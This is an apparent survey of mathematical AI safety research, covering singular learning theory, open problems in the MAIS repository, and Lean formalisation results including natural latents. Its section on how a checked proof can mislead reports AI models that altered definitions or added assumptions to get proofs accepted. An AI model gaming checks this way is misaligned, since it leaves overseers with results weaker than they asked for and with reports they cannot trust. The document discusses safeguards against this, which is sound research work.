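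In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) finds a class of points in polynomial networks where λ is half the number of parameters left after removing the architecture's symmetries. The set of functions the network can compute is singular at these points, so one might expect λ to be lower there.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used λ to influence what a network learns. They trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets, on data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, so it accepts ")(". Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the λ of each algorithm, then reweighted the data to raise the λ of the unwanted one. The share of networks that learned each algorithm shifted as they had predicted.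 This is the most direct evidence that λ matters for selection, though reweighting the data also changes the gradients, which might explain part of the shift.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian

Watanabe's theorem describes a posterior spread over all parameters, but gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and can end where the posterior has little weight. For the loss a²b⁴ above, fits with a = 0 have the higher λ, so the posterior's weight near them shrinks towards zero as n grows. Noiseless gradient descent in continuous time keeps 2a² − b² constant, so if it starts at a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, it ends at a = 0 and b ≈ 0.85, even with more data or longer training. About 35% of starting points in the square lead to fits with the higher λ.

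Noise might help by letting training move between solutions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They argue that the distribution of the weights settles into a version of the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which regions training can reach. Their derivation assumes large batches and a λ that is roughly constant across the region, so it provides little information about which of two solutions training selects when their λ differs, the case that matters here. Wang and Murfet call the match between gradient descent and the posterior a hypothesis, and Cullen and colleagues also leave it open.

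*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why each neuron in a two-layer network trained on modular addition tends to respond to a single frequency, like a sine wave around the circle of residues. Problem MAIS-O60 was to determine whether gradient training forces this on a single neuron with the ReLU activation, max(0, x). *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that for every prime modulus p ≥ 5, it does not.

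In the counterexample, the neuron fires only on the sum 0 + 0 and pushes the output away from the right answer. Training weakens the neuron until it stops firing. Its gradient is then zero, so its weights stop changing. If the starting point is symmetric, the final weights contain every frequency equally. Any starting point close enough to this one also leaves more than one frequency in the weights, so random initialisation has a positive chance of producing a multi-frequency neuron. An appendix drafted by GPT-5.6 Sol adds a case where the neuron keeps firing and memorises one sum.

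### Why λ might matter for alignment

An ordinary test can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers on the test distribution. An estimate of λ might, because λ depends on how the weights produce those answers. AISI asks whether such estimates, taken during training, can predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. If so, developers could stop a run and inspect the model before the change showed up in its behaviour. Answering AISI's question requires experiments on large models.

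The main objection is that the most degenerate solution need not be the intended one. The λ/n result covers only new data from the training distribution, and as Levine points out, nothing in the theory favours the intended behaviour over a shortcut that matches it there. In *CoinRun*, for example, "go right" fits the training levels as well as "go to the coin". The shortcut ignores the coin and so may constrain fewer weights, and if it does, a preference for low λ would favour it. A low λ is therefore not a sign of safety, and λ is better suited to detecting that a mechanism has changed than to showing that the new one is good.

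### Open questions

MAIS-06 asks whether geometric simplicity forces a mechanism that people can read. Fix an odd p and at least 2p − 1 hidden neurons. Neuron j looks up one number for each input, adds them, squares the sum and multiplies a vector Vⱼ by the result:

f(a, b) = Σ Vⱼ (u′ⱼ(a) + u″ⱼ(b))²

For each of the p² inputs, an exact fit outputs the vector with a 1 in position a + b modulo p and 0 elsewhere. In some exact fits, each neuron has a single frequency, and each of its two lookup tables is a constant plus a sine wave of that frequency. The problem is to prove or refute that, in a closed ball containing one of these fits, every exact fit with the smallest local λ has this form, apart from neurons that contribute nothing. The first open case is p = 5 with nine neurons, which has 135 weights.

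This problem is almost ready as stated, but it is grade 2 because the ball still has to be chosen. The network, the fits and λ all have exact definitions, although Mathlib lacks much of the supporting theory. In a wide network, a single-frequency fit can include many pairs of neurons that cancel. With enough pairs, small changes to the weights can produce any small change to the outputs. Every exact fit nearby then has λ = p³/2, including fits with mixed frequencies, so the claim fails in a small enough ball for an uninteresting reason. If the ball must be large enough to contain an exact fit with the lowest λ anywhere, the problem becomes grade 1. A counterexample at p = 5 would show that a low λ doesn't guarantee a readable mechanism, even on a task this simple.

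MAIS-07 concerns deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. Starting from small weights, they learn the components of the target one at a time, strongest first. With two matrices, the learned amount a of a component of strength s follows τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a), where τ is a time constant, so a grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The loss therefore falls in steps, and on each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues find in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) that small-batch noise doesn't fundamentally alter this pattern. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) extends the pattern to convolutional, ReLU and attention networks.

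The problem is to find the right counterpart of λ at these saddles and to determine whether it increases as the loss falls. The usual λ doesn't exist there, because some nearby weights have a lower loss than the saddle and their volume doesn't shrink to zero with ε. Levine suggests measuring the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. The exponent of ε in this volume doesn't increase in steps as the loss falls. It can't exceed 1, because the loss crosses the saddle's value along a surface, and the layer around that surface has a volume of at least a constant times ε. With two matrices, the exponent is exactly 1 at every saddle. In the smallest network, with loss ½(s − ab)², it falls from 1 at the saddle to ½ at the solution.

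Another candidate is the ordinary λ for a simpler task whose whole target is the components learned so far. For two 4-by-4 matrices, a 2005 formula by Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe gives 6, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8 for zero to four learned components, so this version does rise at every step but the last. MAIS-07 is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), because defining its central quantity is part of the problem and the answer depends on the definition. A prover could quickly settle either version, but someone has to argue that the chosen quantity explains something about training.

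Other problems in this literature are about gradient training itself:

| Question | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the MAIS-O60 conjecture hold if softplus, log(1 + eˣ), replaces ReLU? | 1 | Memana's counterexamples need an activation that can be exactly zero, and softplus never is. All the other definitions carry over. |
| MAIS-05: when a network learns to multiply in a finite group, which representations (the counterparts of frequencies) does it use, and how often? | 2 | Someone must choose when a representation counts as learned, and what form the answer may take. |
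| MAIS-08: in a one-dimensional version of the coin game, how often does a trained two-layer network follow "go right" instead of "go to the coin"? | 2 | The answer depends on how the network receives the positions, which the problem leaves as a variable. |
| Does gradient descent prefer solutions with a lower λ? | 2 | Someone must fix the network, the noise and the training time. The a²b⁴ example refutes one version without noise. |

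MAIS-08 is the most useful of these problems for safety, since it concerns behaviour outside the training distribution and needs no Bayesian assumption. It is open even for a network with two hidden neurons trained only with the coin at the end.

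## Machine-checked results and the correctness of formal statements

Lean has checked the proofs of several theorems in this field. These proofs are almost certainly valid, so what remains to be examined is the theorems' statements and assumptions.

### What Lean has checked

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, proved both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems in Lean. Their version of the second theorem states that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if a program can recognise its axioms and it includes IΣ₁, a fragment of PA with restricted induction. They also proved Löb's theorem for any provability formula that satisfies D1 to D3, given the diagonal lemma, then built the standard provability formula and proved that it satisfies all three. Earlier computer proofs of the second theorem had either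 assumed some of these facts or used finite sets in place of arithmetic.

They also proved Solovay's theorem, which concerns GL, a simple logic of □ whose main axiom is a form of Löb's theorem. The theorem implies that GL captures exactly the general laws of provability that PA can prove. The main proofs date from 2024 and 2025 and contain no AI-generated code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses GL to define modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what PA can prove about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal, but CliqueBot isn't because it compares code. Every match between modal agents gives equations with a unique solution. For example, suppose an agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects. If p means "the agent cooperates with its copy", then p ↔ □¬p. The solution is p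 ↔ □⊥, so the agent cooperates with its copy only if PA is inconsistent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* covers programs with limited searches. According to that paper, Berns's 2026 library ModalAgents covers modal agents with unlimited searches.

Geoffrey Irving's Lean proof covers the version of doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which people answer each question "yes" with some fixed probability. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes the result as the correctness of the main protocol, which is the 3/5 guarantee for stable computations. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) explained that the exact figure of 3/5 doesn't matter as long as it is above ½, and called the underlying paper "just a baby step".

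Some projects, such as Lu's work on self-improving agents, check only part of a theory. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. AI agents found its constructions and proofs and wrote the Lean code. Lean checked the paper's own results and one inequality of Kosoy's. The paper takes most of the other published results it uses as hypotheses, so a theorem with such a hypothesis is only as reliable as the result it cites.

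Logical induction still seems to lack a Lean proof. Manifund's *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a funding proposal from a mathematician, lists it among the work to formalise. The orbit theorems on power-seeking and Thornley's shutdown theorems would also be suitable for formalisation in Lean.

### A utility theorem that covers almost nobody

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean to prove the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem on expected utility. With finitely many outcomes, a utility function exists and is essentially unique. But the published version of the continuity axiom is too strong:

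If p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and some other mixture is strictly worse.

The mixtures must give both p and r a positive probability. Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle. Let p and q both be the car, and let r be the bicycle. The three conditions hold, so the axiom requires some gamble between the car and the bicycle to be strictly better than getting the car for certain. But the independence axiom implies that every such gamble is strictly worse. The axioms are therefore consistent only for agents that are indifferent between all lotteries, so the theorem covers only those agents.

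The usual axiom avoids this by requiring p ≻ q ≻ r. The classical theorem is still true, and Lean checked the proof correctly. Someone could have caught the problem quickly by trying, and failing, to prove in Lean that an ordinary agent who prefers cars to bicycles satisfies the axioms.

### The MAIS repository and the Atlas

The MAIS repository began with Levine's survey for mathematicians. While Levine was writing the survey, Claude and GPT models generated over 100 pages of open problems. Levine organised these into eight research agendas and released them for anyone to correct or extend. Levine also used AI models to audit problems, and one audit revealed the gap in Critch's bounded Löb theorem. Brčić's AI Safety Formalization Atlas is a separate project to map formalisation work in AI safety.

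Even the problems selected for the survey can leave choices open. MAIS-03 concerns a network whose activations are sums of a few "feature directions" plus noise. The problem is to determine when a sparse autoencoder, a standard tool for finding such directions, "recovers the true directions". With noise and a finite sample it will almost never recover them exactly, so someone must choose a tolerance (grade 2). MAIS-04 concerns how well a small network can perform when its features must overlap as little as possible. Its suggested starting point is to prove or refute that penalising the average squared overlap during training lowers the largest overlap. The answer may depend on the strength of the penalty, so this is also grade 2.

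### Natural latents

Natural latents come from John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on when two minds must share a concept. *Natural Latents* considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, called a latent. Alice wants to know when her latent must be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

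A deterministic natural latent Λ, with error ε, meets these conditions:

- Mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, so once we know Λ, the observables tell us almost nothing about each other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, so either observable almost determines Λ.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a good example. We can estimate it precisely from any region of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about a distant region from the details of this one.

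If ε = 0, these conditions are exactly what Alice needs. Bob's latent must also mediate, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given it. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, so it must be constant once Bob's latent is given. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice has a guarantee only if her latent is a function of each. Approximate versions of both arguments also hold. For alignment, Alice could be an AI system and Bob a person who wants to understand its concepts. The theorem assumes that they already agree on all predictions about the observables and on how to divide the world into observables.

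A stochastic natural latent meets a weaker redundancy condition: I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε. Each observable only has to provide about as much information about Λ as both together do. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 500. The bias mediates between the batches, and each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it, but 500 tosses don't determine its later digits. The bias is therefore approximately a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one.

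Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, because I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) can't exceed H(Λ | X₁). Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that, conversely, if a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, then a deterministic one, possibly a different variable, exists with error at most a small multiple of ε. They wanted this result because stochastic latents are easier to find in data, while deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees.

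### From a $500 bounty to a Lean proof

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. In August, after about four months, they announced their own, with a bound of 9ε. It had three main steps:

1. Replace Λ with a new latent drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given one observable. One redundancy condition now holds exactly. An earlier theorem of theirs implied that the other errors would grow by only a small factor.
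2. Improve this latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge any two of its values that can occur with the same observations. This raises no error, and the observations then determine the latent exactly.

In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the earlier theorem behind step 1 was false. A likely reason is that KL divergence weights errors by each outcome's probability. Resampling can make a rare outcome more common, so an error that hardly counted before now counts heavily. Lorell then proved a similar theorem for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, but this did not repair the proof. *Natural Latents*, which Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten because of the result, now carries a note that the proof had a fatal flaw.

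About a year after the failed proof, Lorell spent a month experimenting with language models that write Lean, and obtained a new one. It shows that for any finite observables and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

with C = 1771. Lorell published no version of the argument in prose and did not try to explain where the number came from.

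Others, also working with AI models, lowered C to 698, 517 and 96, and then to below 7. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested a best constant of about 1.838, but people soon found distributions that require a constant above 1.93, then 1.96, and finally 2. The proof of the last bound uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic outside Lean.

The best constant is therefore above 2 and below 7. The question of whether C = 3 is enough, for example, is ready as stated (grade 1). Lorell expects a nearly tight bound to have a more informative proof. The new constant isn't directly comparable with the old 9, because it bounds the sum of the deterministic errors. If each stochastic error is at most ε, C = 7 guarantees only that this sum is at most 21ε.

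To decide whether KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence is the right measure of error, someone must first choose a definition (grade 2). The theory is meant to explain why many different minds would converge on the same concepts, but that question has not yet been stated mathematically (grade 3), because nobody has specified the minds or what counts as the same concept.

### A small change that makes the theorem false

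One contributor wanted a stricter theorem, in which Γ's mediation error is no larger than Λ's and Γ's total redundancy error is at most a constant times Λ's. A reader posted a counterexample found by Claude Opus 5.

Let X₁ be a fair coin toss, and let X₂ be a copy of it that is wrong with probability q. The latent Λ reveals X₁ with probability λ and is otherwise blank. The table gives the errors in bits for q = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

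| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ | 0.526 | 0.005 | 0.530 |
| Γ is constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Γ = X₁ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

1. Λ removes a share λ of the mutual information between X₁ and X₂, so its mediation error is slightly below that of a constant Γ. The stricter theorem therefore rules out a constant Γ.
2. There are only four combinations of X₁ and X₂, so we can check every other function. Each has a redundancy error of at least h(q), the entropy of a coin with bias q, which here is 0.469.
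3. Λ's redundancy error is λh(q), so the ratio is at least 1/λ, or 100 in this case. As λ shrinks, the ratio grows without limit and no constant works.

The theorem Lorell proved still holds here, since Γ = X₁ has a lower total than Λ. The stricter version fails because a latent can mix two strategies at random, which a function of the observables can't do.

The same reply suggested allowing Γ's mediation error to be up to some fixed multiple of Λ's. This example doesn't refute that proposal, but another does. Let Λ be a hidden fair coin toss, and let X₁ and X₂ be independent readings of it, each wrong 45% of the time. Λ's mediation error is zero, and so is any multiple of it, which again rules out a constant Γ. Every other function has a redundancy error of almost one bit, about 70 times Λ's 0.014. This ratio grows without limit as the readings' error rate approaches 50%.

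### How a checked proof can mislead

Two definitions of provability can apply to exactly the same sentences and still differ in whether a theory can prove its own consistency. Saitou and Noguchi give an example. A sentence is "Rosser-provable" if it has a proof and its negation has no shorter one. In a consistent theory, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. But since the theory can refute a contradiction, it can also prove that no contradiction is Rosser-provable. If "consistent" is defined this way, the theory proves its own consistency. This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because Rosser provability doesn't satisfy all of the derivability conditions D1 to D3 that the theorem requires.

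An AI system that is rewarded for finishing a proof may make the theorem easier to prove. The Manifund proposal reports that Claude Code has changed definitions to do this, and a researcher who checked Lorell's theorem has seen AI models add assumptions. Lean doesn't report an error in either case.

A proof can establish a weaker property than its author intended. After Lorell's result, another contributor used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observables, and was happy with the definitions. After a reader asked a question, it became clear that the proof covered only "weak" redundancy, where we can still recover the latent after dropping any one observable. The contributor had meant "strong" redundancy, where each observable is enough by itself. The difference can be large. For example, if three people each know one point on a random line modulo 5, any two of them can work out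 where the line crosses the vertical axis, but one alone may learn nothing about it. The contributor later proved bounds for both kinds.

The advertised result may also differ from the main theorem in the code. When the constant for natural latents fell to 698, an AI reviewer noticed that the project's general theorems still stated 1771. Both statements were true, and the reviewer reported the mismatch openly. Levine describes a similar problem, in which a proof is correct but its statement is weaker than the user wanted, to illustrate how a vague specification can cause an AI system to fail after deployment.

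### Safeguards

A reader of Lorell's announcement had AI models check the new proof for exploits, and the checks found none. This is weak evidence, because models that read AI-written text may repeat its mistakes. Before Lorell announced the proof, a researcher had written a Lean version of the conjecture by hand, and a small amount of extra code connected Lorell's proof to this independent statement. This is better evidence, because two people would have had to make the same mistake separately for the result to be wrong in the same way.

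The researcher then ran the proof through Comparator, a tool that *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) credits to the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. A person supplies a target file with the definitions and the statement, and with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator checks that the submitted solution proves the same statement, so an AI system can't change the statement unnoticed. It can't detect a mistake in the target file, so it would have accepted a proof from Li's continuity axiom.

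The Manifund proposal recommends that people write the definitions and theorem statements without AI help, and add small test lemmas to check that the definitions behave as expected. AI systems would write most of the proofs. This works best when the statement is much shorter than the proof, as it is for natural latents.

Other tools make the human's task easier. *Lean Atlas* (2026) picks out the definitions that someone must check to confirm that a theorem means what its author intended. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has an appendix that explains its Lean statements to readers who don't know the language and lists which parts of the proofs Lean has checked. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether a formal statement is correct, and gives the model a list of Lean's surprising conventions, such as 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers.

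### Definitions or proofs

According to the Manifund proposal, theoretical AI safety currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. Researchers would like to prove that an AI system is safe, for example, but have no good mathematical definition of "safe". Kosoy, by contrast, expects proof assistants to speed up agent foundations greatly.

The natural latents case supports Kosoy's view. Wentworth and Lorell had exact definitions and a clear conjecture, but they still spent most of four months on a proof that turned out to be wrong. Using language models and Lean, Lorell settled the question in about a month, and others improved the constant more than 250-fold. However, one contributor who had spent a great deal of computing time on the problem doubted that it was especially important to wider research on natural latents. A question can attract a lot of proving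 effort because it is well defined, even if other questions matter more.

For the questions that matter most to safety, the Manifund view is more convincing. Nobody can give a prover the agent-structure problem, or the claim that an agent won't manipulate its off switch, until someone defines the central terms. But provers can help with that work too, by making bad definitions easier to test. Claude's counterexample showed in a single comment that the stricter version of the natural latents theorem was false. Asking a prover for an agent that has a strict preference and satisfies Li's axioms would have shown that there was none. Researchers who propose a definition of "resisting shutdown" could test it by asking a prover for an agent that meets the definition but clearly shouldn't.
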